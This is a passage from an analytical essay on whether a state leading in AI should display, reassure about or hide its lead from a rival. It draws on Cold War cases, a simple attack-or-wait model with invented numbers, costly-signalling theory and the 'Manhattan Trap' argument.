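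In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, a reply to the article, Allison and Herzog (2020) warn that technology could spread. A rival that learns what is possible may try to copy a capability as well as counter it. This matters a great deal in AI, where copying can start from the product itself.

### Displays meant to make a rival spend

States also reveal weapons to make a rival waste money. Mahnken's examples come mostly from American competition with Soviet air defences. Between 1945 and the early 1960s the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons, and American strategists expected new bombers to keep it spending. The United States therefore had good reason to develop the B-1 bomber in the open. The aircraft was designed to fly under Soviet radar, and because its development was public, Moscow knew years in advance that it would need new radars,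 interceptors and missiles. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, but President Reagan revived it in 1981 and the Air Force bought 100.

The United States developed the F-117 stealth fighter in secret, but in 1975 the American press reported that the Pentagon was paying for research on an aircraft that radar could not see. In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology, partly to answer election-year criticism of the B-1 bomber's cancellation and partly because the budget was about to become too large to hide. He did not reveal the F-117 itself, which entered service in 1983 and stayed secret until November 1988. The Soviet military still reacted, and its air defence budget grew by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service.

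The B-2 stealth bomber shows the drawbacks of secrecy. The Air Force ranked security above the aircraft's performance, schedule and price, which added perhaps 10–15% to the cost. An engineer still sold the Soviets information about the bomber's radar. Members of Congress worried that the Pentagon was using secrecy to avoid scrutiny, and in 1986 the Air Force published the programme's overall cost.

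The Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984, went further and involved deception. Officials planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. Mahnken reports that the early interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work, and that officials made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find before the successful fourth test. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), by the auditors of the US Congress, reports that the deception plan covered only the first two tests and did not affect their results. It found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress about the fourth. The Pentagon dropped the deception, partly because Moscow would have doubted American technology more if it had discovered the bluff.

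Mahnken thinks a state should consider how much its rival cares about a capability, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how quickly and at what cost the rival can respond, and how soon the leading state can take the next step. He also warns against using the strategy that worked against the Soviet Union on China, whose economy is far larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy was. The United States could win a spending contest with Moscow even when it had to spend more than Moscow did, but it could not do that with Beijing.

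His cases are stronger evidence that a display can change a rival's budget than that it can prevent an attack. If a display leads a rival to spend more, it may do the opposite of what an AI leader wants, since the extra money could go into a competing AI programme.

### Whether a display makes attacking worse than waiting

The invented numbers in the attack-or-wait model help show why it is hard to protect an AI project by displaying its strength. If the display convinces the rival that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage, q rises to 1 and waiting is worth only 0.05 to the rival. The display then deters an attack only if it also lowers the attack's value, p − c, below 0.05.

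With the original chance of winning (p = 0.40) and cost of attacking (c = 0.15), the rival would attack. If the display both cuts p to 0.25 and raises c to 0.25, an attack is worth nothing and the rival waits. Neither change is enough alone, because an attack is still worth 0.10 with only the lower p and 0.15 with only the higher c.

A display can provoke an attack even while making the attack look less promising. Suppose the rival at first puts q at 0.30. Waiting is worth 0.365 to it and attacking is worth 0.25, so it waits. The leader then demonstrates a powerful new model. The rival raises q to 0.80 and lowers p to 0.30 because it now expects to face better defences. Attacking is now worth only 0.15, but waiting is worth 0.14, so the rival attacks.

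This suggests that a leader worried about an attack on its project should show that it can survive or punish one. It could reveal that it keeps copies of its models in several places, that its networks have withstood serious attempts at intrusion, or that it can trace a saboteur. Each disclosure lowers p or raises c without revealing much about how fast the models are improving. But a leader that reveals its backups may help the rival find them. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction also want the leader to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

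Ordinary aggression is easier to deter by showing a lead. A rival planning to invade a neighbour cares about the current balance of forces, and evidence that AI has improved the leader's defences makes the invasion look less attractive. But AI improves quickly, so a rival that sees what the leader can do today will also revise its guess about next year. If it concludes that its chances will only get worse, the display may lead it to invade sooner.

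### The Gilpatric speech of October 1961

The United States once revealed a large strategic lead in a single speech, and its rival's behaviour afterwards can be studied. During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy had accused the Eisenhower administration of allowing a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged this belief by boasting about his missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 the new administration had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara embarrassed the White House when he mentioned this to reporters.

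On 21 October Gilpatric made the point deliberately to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* called the speech the administration's sternest warning yet to Russia and noted that Kennedy and the State Department had approved it. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman* quotes Gilpatric as saying that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts, and that any enemy move that brought American nuclear forces into play "would be an act of self-destruction". He also said that after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could by striking first. In War and Peace in the Nuclear Age's *Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he linked the speech to the dispute over Western access to Berlin and to discussions inside NATO.

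The speech satisfied the first three premises well. Moscow was almost certain to notice it, and Khrushchev had good reason to believe it because he knew how few long-range missiles he had. He could not close the gap quickly, since building missiles takes years. Gilpatric also revealed little, because he did not explain that spy satellites had supplied much of the evidence. He was describing forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, and facts of that kind lower p − c.

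The speech's deterrent effect is harder to establish. Khrushchev had threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany by the end of 1961, which would have put Western access to Berlin at risk, but he dropped the deadline on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. On 27 October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin crossing point, and on 30 October the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded. Khrushchev never carried out his threat. American strength may have restrained him, but the Berlin Wall, which East Germany had begun building in August, had already stopped the flight of refugees, his most urgent problem.

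The following spring Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and historians disagree about whether the speech helped cause this. Some think it did, because Gilpatric had publicly exposed a weakness that Khrushchev had been hiding with boasts. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles, and by placing some in Cuba it could threaten American cities without waiting for new long-range ones. In his memoirs Khrushchev wrote that the missiles would protect Cuba and even out the balance of power.

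Khrushchev, however, had known he was behind long before Gilpatric said so. The United States also kept building weapons, and by the middle of 1962 it had about 5,000 strategic warheads, as well as missiles in Turkey close to the Soviet border. An American-backed force had invaded Cuba in April 1961, which gave Khrushchev a separate reason to defend the island. To show that the speech itself mattered, historians would need evidence that he was troubled by losing his bluff and not only by being weaker. The speech probably added to the pressure on him, but the imbalance would have troubled him without it.

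False claims of a lead had also done damage. Khrushchev's boasts had helped create the myth of a missile gap. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* argues that this myth worsened relations between the superpowers and contributed to the deployment of the American missiles in Europe that later worried him.

In Cuba, Khrushchev looked for a quick way to improve his position instead of accepting it or attacking the United States. The simple model leaves out this third choice, which may be the most likely response to a display of AI strength. A Chinese government convinced that it was far behind could try to steal American models or buy smuggled chips long before it considered an attack.

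### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted who could use it because it was good at breaking into computer systems. The company revealed what the model could do while keeping most outsiders from examining it, which is roughly what Holmes recommends for weapons. But Anthropic is a private company, and nobody has shown that the US government planned the announcement as a signal to China.

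Green and Long's two conditions lead to different conclusions for different parts of the capability. A particular software flaw that Mythos finds can stop being useful within days, because its owner can repair it once they know about it. The ability to find such flaws lasts much longer, since a rival would have to secure a whole country's software to make it useless. A state can therefore reveal that it has such a model with less risk than if it revealed one of the flaws as proof, though the announcement would still prompt defenders everywhere to start looking for flaws.

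In May 2026, just before President Trump's state visit to China, the Los Angeles Times reported that American and Chinese officials had quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI. Officials told the newspaper that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions. A senior American official said Washington wanted to use the leaders' meeting to open a conversation but had not decided what form the channel should take.

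The best-documented change was in Washington. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue with China. He said the team had not been particularly interested, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Beijing had also shown little interest earlier. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, according to people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Later that year, however, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

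There is some evidence that people in China believed the display. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that leaders of Chinese laboratories had complained about their shortage of computing power even before it appeared. But the Chinese government may have drawn different conclusions from the engineers he was describing. Most of the insiders the Los Angeles Times consulted thought that Beijing cared more about applying AI across its economy than about building the most general system. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, described a suspicion in Washington that this apparent focus on applications is a trick to hide a secret programme.

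None of this shows that Mythos deterred China. There is no public evidence that Beijing was planning an attack in April and then dropped the idea. A government may want an emergency channel because it fears accidents or criminals, not because it has accepted the other side's lead. Axios reported that Washington announced a channel for AI incidents in September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. By then five months had passed, and American officials had restricted foreign access to the stronger Mythos 5, so it is impossible to tell how much Mythos Preview contributed.

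### Bargaining from a clear lead

Some strategists want to use a visible lead to obtain an agreement. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States and its allies should first build a lead that China could see it would not overcome, and then offer it a deal. China would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. He hoped the offer would also remove China's temptation to sabotage the American project as a last resort.

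Unlike a bare display of the lead, the proposal tries to make waiting more attractive to the rival. But it does not solve the commitment problem, since nothing would bind the United States to the deal afterwards. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the United States to wait until its victory is obvious before offering the deal, and a rival that sees this coming may act earlier. An offer made while the lead is smaller would be easier to believe, though China would have less reason to accept it.

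Beijing may not react to a clear lead as he expects. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". The Los Angeles Times also describes a pattern in earlier negotiations, including those over trade and cybersecurity, in which Beijing won concessions by stressing how far behind it was. A follower can cite the leader's boasts to argue for better terms.

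Trump has repeatedly said in public that the United States is ahead of China in AI. Chinese officials can learn little from this, because he would have reasons to say it whether the lead was large, small or shrinking. Gilpatric's claim was more believable partly because it contradicted what Kennedy had told voters a year earlier. A government rarely embarrasses its own president to support a bluff.

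## Showing a lead to reassure a rival

A leader can try to deter its rival by making an attack look worse, or to reassure it by making waiting look better. Two kinds of claim can make waiting look better. In the attack-or-wait model, a claim about capability, such as "we are not as far ahead as you fear", lowers q, the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage. A claim about intent, such as "we will not use our lead to destroy you", raises t, the share the rival expects to keep if the leader does gain that advantage.

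### Capability and intent

With the same invented numbers, if Beijing puts q at 0.80, waiting is worth 0.14 to it and attacking 0.25. If Washington let Chinese scientists test its best unreleased model and they found it only a few months ahead of their own, Beijing might lower q to 0.30. Waiting would then be worth 0.365, and Beijing would have no reason to attack, even though Washington had promised nothing.

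Beijing could not learn from the test what Washington would do with a larger lead. An American government that planned to dominate China would get the same result, because it would not yet have the means. The result would also go out of date with the next model. A leader that is far ahead cannot use this method honestly, since the truth would frighten its rival.

If the rival believes a promise of restraint, the promise works however large the lead becomes. Suppose the leader convinces its rival that it would leave the rival a share of 0.30 after the shift instead of 0.05. Waiting is now worth 0.30 to the rival even if it is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage (q = 1). Attacking is still worth only 0.25, so the rival does better by keeping the peace.

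It is hard for a leading state to persuade a rival that its intentions are friendly. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a state whose power is growing has strong reasons to look friendly whether or not it is. If it reveals hostile aims early, others will act against it while they still can. American officials faced this problem when judging China's intentions in the early 2000s. China cooperated with institutions led by the United States, but it would have done the same if it had meant to overturn them later. In AI, the United States may be the rising power, and China has to guess whether its good behaviour is sincere.

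A threat doesn't have this weakness. If a rising state shows that it is willing to fight today, its rival can expect it to be at least as willing when it is stronger.

### Signals that cost something

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten a rival's survival as a state, which is what the rival fears most. Restraint means choosing not to do this even with AI that would make it easy. They argue that restraint would serve American interests because a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won.

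A government's private assurances prove little because it can give them whatever its intentions. A costly signal is an act that a rival believes because a state with other intentions would find it too costly. Patell and Guest take their list of such signals from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which classifies them by whether the state bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards.

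A state ties its hands when it ensures that breaking its word would hurt it. For example, an American president could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. To back this up, the government could have developers write the principle into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave, and require a public process for any change. A later government that broke the vow would lose the trust of voters and allies.

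That penalty has to be larger than what the leader would gain by breaking its promise. In the invented numbers, a leader has 0.70 after the shift if it keeps the promise and 0.95 if it breaks it, so the penalty must be worth at least 0.25, a quarter of everything the two sides are contesting. Ordinary embarrassment is unlikely to be nearly that large a penalty. If the penalty were large enough, even an aggressive government would keep the promise, and the rival would not have to work out which kind of government it faced.

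The evidence is mixed on whether voters punish leaders who break assurances to a rival. Yoder notes that the public tends to punish leaders who back down from a threat, but that a hawkish public has little reason to punish one who breaks a promise to an adversary. In several experiments, the penalty for breaking assurances was weaker than the penalty for abandoning threats, or absent. Patell and Guest cite another survey experiment that found public commitments can make assurances credible.

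They also suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, so that a president who wanted to attack a rival would have to defy Congress openly. The wording of such a law would matter. A war powers bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. That wording might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

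Sunk costs are costs that a state pays now whatever it does later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives AI examples such as licensing rules for algorithms and heavy investment in testing facilities. Such spending can show a willingness to fight, since a bluffing government will not want to pay for a war it doesn't intend to have, but it is a poor sign of restraint. A restrained government would pay up to the cost of a preventive war to avoid one. An aggressive government would pay that much plus whatever it expected to gain by dominating its rival later, so any price high enough to deter it would also deter the restrained government.

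Installment costs are costs that a state will have to pay in the future whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. CSET's examples for AI are tools that track the use of chips in data centres and continued verification of AI systems. Patell and Guest make the same objection here, since an aggressive government would keep paying until it was ready to strike. The expense of inspections would therefore not reassure a rival, though the inspectors' findings still might.

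A reducible cost is one that a state pays at the start and can recover later if it behaves in a certain way. Quek's examples concern threats, such as building bomb shelters, which save lives if the state goes to war. Patell and Guest apply the idea to reassurance, so that the state recovers its costs by keeping the peace. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it tried to dominate a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

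Quek's experiments give some support to this approach. Reducible costs made signals more believable even when the costs were low, while the other three kinds of signal became more believable only when their cost was high. But for the chip arrangement to work, the two sides would have to agree how many chips were enough and whether the United States could ever take them home. An aggressive government might also recover the chips by force, although it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which is harder than the attack alone. Patell and Guest themselves think Washington would be very unlikely to accept such terms today.

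Their last category, foreclosure guarantees, would make trampling impossible or nearly impossible, not just expensive. Developers could train models to refuse to help with it, similar to Delaney's proposal to write limits into the rules that govern American models. Chips could block certain capabilities. Engineers could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked, which Patell and Guest call active shields. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself when it enters the rival's airspace. The missile only has to detect its own location, whereas a shield has to detect correctly whether a war has begun, and either side might try to fool it.

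A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would have nothing left to fear from the lead. But developers cannot yet train models to refuse reliably, and users often find ways around the refusals. A model that refused to design weapons might still do research that led to them, or help build a successor without the safeguard. Even if the United States solved these problems, its rival would have to be confident that no other powerful model existed in secret.

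### When power grows or governments change

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that affect every costly signal, and they think that AI makes both worse.

One difficulty is the power shift problem. A signal has to impose a cost that will still matter once the leader is far stronger, and a cost that looks large today may not. If AI makes the American economy grow enormously, Washington might be able to lose a deposit of several hundred billion dollars without much regret. Delaney notes that other countries could no longer put pressure on it either. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The second idea shows how hard the problem is, since it is difficult to imagine a government giving up world dominance to get artefacts back.

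The other, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. The standard theory of signalling assumes that a state is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way. But elections bring in new leaders, and existing leaders may want more as dominance comes within reach. Beijing might be entirely convinced that the present administration means well and still fear the next one. Choosing officials carefully would help only a little, because no official has ever had power on this scale, so nobody's record shows how they would use it.

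In Patell and Guest's model, a rival will hold back only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss from being trampled. In the invented example, if the leader promises a share of 0.30, the rival gives up 0.05 by attacking and would lose 0.25 if the promise failed, which gives a limit of 20%. If Beijing were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, it would attack once it thought the chance of a broken promise was above that limit. This is a demanding standard for a country that holds a presidential election every four years.

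A bigger penalty can offset a growing prize, but it deters a new government only if that government minds the penalty. For changing intentions, Patell and Guest recommend a more modest remedy, continuous diplomacy, so that Chinese officials regularly receive new evidence of what the people in charge in Washington want.

### A rival that has doubts

All of this assumes the hardest case, in which the rival is sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would want to use it for trampling. Patell and Guest think real governments would doubt each of these. Reassurance would then be easier, because it would only have to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack.

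The effect on the numbers is large. Suppose again that the leader promises a share of 0.30 and that the rival gets 0.05 if the promise fails:

| The rival's estimate of q | How sure it must be that the leader will keep the promise |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 55% |
| 0.70 | 37% |
| 0.55 or less | No assurance needed |

A rival that thinks the leader will probably, but not certainly, gain a decisive advantage can accept a promise it only half believes. The rival may also expect to catch up within a few years, so that the promise has to hold only until then. The leader needs to earn less trust if it can reassure the rival about its own capabilities, and more if it boasts about them.

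A rival's uncertainty doesn't always help the leader, though. A government that knew the facts might put q at 0.30, while one that knew little might imagine a secret breakthrough and put it at 0.80. Patell and Guest's argument holds only if uncertainty makes the rival less afraid. If it makes the rival more afraid, the leader may have to show how small its lead is before a promise can help.

The rival also has to believe that the promise covers private companies as well as the government. These companies build the American models, and Washington might say truthfully that it has no plans for them. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions at the board game Go. These researchers consistently treated the abilities of DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, as an extension of American state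 power. An assurance that covered only government systems would probably not satisfy them.

### Whether rivals can learn to trust each other

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend mutual assured AI malfunction, are much more pessimistic. They claim that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. They say an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

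This argument is persuasive about words, and Patell and Guest agree that words alone are weak evidence. But they object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could deliberately build trust by showing restraint. Most of the disagreement depends on how sure the rival is. With the invented numbers, a rival that thinks the leader only 50% likely to keep its promise attacks if q is 1, as Hendrycks and Khoja would predict, but waits if q is 0.70.

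A more general theory explains how suspicious states can come to trust each other. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains the reasoning and tests it. Two states each choose whether to cooperate with or exploit the other. A state that wants only security prefers mutual cooperation, while a hostile state prefers to exploit a cooperative partner. Neither knows which kind the other is.

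The two states play twice, and the second round matters more. If the stakes in the first round are tiny, a hostile state will cooperate to set up a larger betrayal, so its cooperation does not show that it is trustworthy. If the stakes are too high, even a state that wants only security will not risk cooperating. Kydd showed that there is always a range in between where only the trustworthy state cooperates, however little the two trust each other at the start. If both cooperate in the first round, they can then cooperate safely in the second.

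This range can be calculated from the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use. If each side thinks there is a 20% chance that the other wants only security, the first-round stakes must be between 40% and about 67% of the second-round stakes. If each side puts the chance at 10%, they must be between 20% and 25%. So less trust calls for a smaller first step and leaves much less room for error in choosing its size.

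This is a serious obstacle in AI. If the later round offers a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed power, the earlier test has to put a substantial fraction of that advantage at risk. An American government that planned to dominate China would willingly pass a small test, such as sharing some safety research. Kydd's game also gives both states the chance to exploit each other, whereas in AI only the leader would have that chance. Yoder and Haynes report that reassurance is still possible in theory in later models where power is shifting, though they accept that it is harder.

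People also trust less readily than the theory predicts. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory experiment, players who wanted to cooperate recognized each other best when the first-round stakes were moderate, as Kydd expected. But they cooperated much less often than his model implies, and low initial trust made cooperation noticeably harder. Leaders may well do no better than these volunteers, since their advisers' job is to expect the worst.

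Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* discusses how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev set out to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In 1988 he announced large unilateral cuts to Soviet forces, which a government planning to invade Western Europe would not have wanted to make. His case shows that old enemies can come to trust each other, but his task was easier than that of a state leading in AI, because the Soviet Union was in decline. Yoder points out that others worry less about the future intentions of a state that is losing power.

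### Whether the leader has to reveal its lead

A leader must reveal something to reassure a rival about its capabilities, but most signals of intent don't require this. A government can promise not to launch a first strike with AI-enabled weapons, or write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, without saying whether it has such weapons or how good its models are. These commitments also cover capabilities it may gain later.

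A rival may still draw conclusions from the timing of a rule change. Patell and Guest propose changing the rules for Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most secret projects, so that the defence secretary could no longer withhold details of AI-derived weapons from most members of the oversight committees. They admit the change could suggest to a rival that such weapons were on the way, and so speed up the race or even provoke an attack. They think the benefits probably outweigh the danger, because a change in oversight rules is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near.

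Foreclosure guarantees require much more disclosure. To be sure that no dangerous model exists, a rival would have to know about every powerful model and perhaps track most of the computing power in the United States. The leader would have to stop keeping its lead secret to offer the strongest reassurance.

A leader has good reasons to start early, before anyone has a lead that could become decisive. The rival's estimate of q is still low, so it needs less trust, and penalties that would mean little to a dominant power still matter to the leader. A new rule is also less likely to look like evidence of a breakthrough when none is in sight, and neither government can be sure it will be the one to benefit from having no rule. The main drawback is that an early promise has to last through more elections. Governments also have little reason to accept burdensome limits against a danger that seems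 remote. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will hurry to adopt verification without a strong cause, which they see in the threat of sabotage.

A state may also reassure its rival through the ordinary openness of its government. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that hiding a hostile plan leads to worse policy, because officials have to discuss the plan and secrecy restricts who may talk to whom. So when a state's policymaking is hard to conceal, the absence of visible hostility is evidence that it means no harm. American politics is unusually open to outside observers, which helps Washington reassure rivals if what those observers see is peaceful. The more Washington closes off its decisions about AI to protect its lead, the less Beijing can learn from finding nothing alarming.

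## Hiding a lead to avoid an attack

A leading state that cannot convince its rival that it will show restraint might instead hide how far ahead it is. The case for hiding the lead assumes that rivals attack only what they know about, that the secret will hold until an attack could no longer undo the lead, and that if the rival finds out early, the leader will be no worse off than if it had been open from the start. Whether the secret holds depends on spies, satellites and talkative staff, but the other two assumptions are doubtful even if it holds for a while.

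### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans call for a race to superintelligence because they assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand what is at stake and act rationally to protect themselves. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) does not defend these assumptions, but argues that anyone who holds both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, because a Chinese government that reasoned the same way would see an American project as a threat to its survival.

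Such a government might attack despite American nuclear weapons. Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so Beijing could hope to keep a cyber or conventional attack limited, and might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game, described by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2024, that modelled a race to build transformative AI. The players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues thought that, without a treaty protecting other states' autonomy, a state that had fallen behind "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks".

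The game is some evidence that a known lead provokes attacks, though players may fight more readily than governments because they risk no real losses. It is weaker evidence that hiding a lead prevents attacks. To test that, researchers would have to run games in which some teams choose whether to disclose a breakthrough and the others have to guess, then compare the results with games in which every breakthrough is public.

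Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could race without a significant risk of great-power war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its nuclear-armed rivals have not realized what superintelligence would mean. But then the United States would have no reason to race, since the usual reason is that its rivals are racing too. The second is that China thinks its own chance of winning the race is good enough that an attack is not worth the risk. That would require a very close race, so the leader would lose the safety margin that advocates often give as a reason for getting ahead. The third is that the United States misleads its rivals about its progress.

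They doubt that a state could hide its lead. States already struggle to protect a trained model's parameters from foreign spies, and China could also watch energy use, construction, supply chains and what researchers were doing. Cutting a project off from outside networks and keeping its staff under surveillance would be expensive and might drive away the best scientists. Secrecy would probably also mean gathering the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

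Katzke and Futerman add a dilemma about espionage. If spies can steal the research, much of the lead disappears. If they cannot, the rival has no way to keep up and a stronger reason to attack. So a project whose existence is known but whose methods are secret may be more likely to be attacked than one that leaks.

Katzke and Futerman's doubts about secrecy apply more strongly to hiding a project's existence than to hiding its results. Beijing could know that American companies were trying to build superintelligence and still think they were five years from it when they were one year away. Power use and construction show how much a company is spending but not how good its models are, and companies also build data centres to serve ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a project would be harder to spot if developers could spread training over many sites or train with much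 less computing power.

They want both sides to hold back instead. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back whenever it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. This threshold is low because joint restraint is worth so much more than a race. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% sure of the other. Secrecy makes joint restraint harder, because a state that hides its work cannot show that it is holding back.

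A secret project would also worry people at home. If superintelligence gave a state a decisive advantage over others, the few people controlling it would have a similar advantage over everyone else in their country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, and that a government racing in secret would leave too little time and openness for political oversight.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

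The original Manhattan Project was secret, so a proposal to repeat it for AI might seem to call for secrecy. The best-known such proposal came in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. Their first recommendation was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what Katzke and Futerman mean by superintelligence.

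The recommendation calls for Congress to give the executive branch funding and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also calls for the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which would put the project's orders ahead of others. It does not call for secrecy, and the commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive. He compared the plan with the Apollo programme as well as the Manhattan Project because the government had carried out both through contracts with industry.

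In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as the model because it involved all of society, while the Manhattan Project had a narrow focus. Apollo was also more open, since President Kennedy announced its goal to the world before anyone knew how to reach it.

A president could still classify the results of such a programme. But the commission had already published the programme's purpose, and Congress would have to debate its funding. Rivals would know that the United States meant to win and would have to guess how close it was. This combination is bad for the leader in the attack-or-wait model, whose numbers are invented, because the rival has reason to expect only a small share after the shift and must guess q, the chance of a decisive advantage. If private advocates wanted secrecy, they have made the same mistake. Katzke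 and Futerman point out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Kuiken also said he had persuaded his colleagues by telling them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He was recommending an expensive programme because of what China might be hiding. If an adviser in Beijing reasons the same way about the United States, a lack of evidence of an American breakthrough will not reassure him.

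### What silence tells a rival

If the leader hides its best models and says nothing about them, its rival can still learn from the silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why, in work on sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. The seller with the best goods will offer proof, because otherwise buyers will assume the goods are average. Buyers then know that a silent seller does not have the best goods, so the seller with the second-best also has a reason to offer proof. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers assume that any silent seller has the worst goods.

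A leader that fears an attack would want its rival to know if it is not close to a decisive advantage. If every leader that was not close could prove it, the rival would conclude that a silent leader was close.

Usually some of them could not. Suppose that the rival puts the chance that the leader is close to a decisive advantage at 0.30. A leader that is close always hides, and one that is not close can prove it with probability d and does so whenever it can. After a silence, the rival's estimate becomes

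0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70(1 − d)).

In the original example, the rival attacks once its estimate passes about 0.56. If d is 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.46, so the rival waits and hiding works. If d is 0.8, the estimate rises to 0.68 and the rival attacks. Hiding stops working once d passes about two-thirds.

The point at which silence becomes dangerous also depends on how worried the rival was beforehand:

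| The rival's estimate before the silence | Silence leads to an attack if d is above about |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 0.30 | 0.7 |
| 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 |

Hiding can also lead to more attacks than openness would. If the rival always knew the truth, it would attack only the leaders that were close, which is 30% of cases. When leaders can hide their progress, the rival attacks no one if d is 0.5. If d is 0.8, it attacks every silent leader, which is 44% of cases. These include the 14% of cases in which the leader was not close but could not prove it.

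In AI, d is probably low. A leader can let its rival test a model, but the test shows only what that model can do, and the rival needs to know that no stronger one exists. The leader could also hand over a weakened version. Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of AI capability as imprecise, lacking in scientific rigour and often wrong, so even an honest test might be inconclusive. No one knows how much capability a state would need for a decisive advantage, either. A leader whose systems were about to automate AI research might be close to such an advantage without realizing it, and the unravelling argument requires the silent party to know the truth. Proving its capability could also harm the leader, since access to a model helps the rival copy it.

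If so, a rival learns little from silence, which favours hiding. But harmless leaders often cannot prove that they are harmless. A rival that already puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 0.60 will attack unless it sees such proof, and with d at 0.1, nine out of ten harmless leaders have none.

A leader can make its silence less informative by also staying silent when it could prove it was not close. Suppose that d is 0.8 but half the leaders that could prove this choose not to, perhaps to look strong to other enemies. The effect is the same as a d of 0.4, and the rival's estimate after a silence is 0.42, low enough for it to wait. This works only if the leader starts early. A government that publishes test results for years and stops after a breakthrough reveals when the breakthrough happened.

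### Models in which uncertainty matters

The calculation above takes the leader's progress as given. Some political scientists and economists have studied what happens when states choose how much to arm, knowing that other states may be unable to see the result.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that transparency keeps the peace. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, not from economic growth as the usual theory of preventive war assumes, and a state can choose not to invest. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

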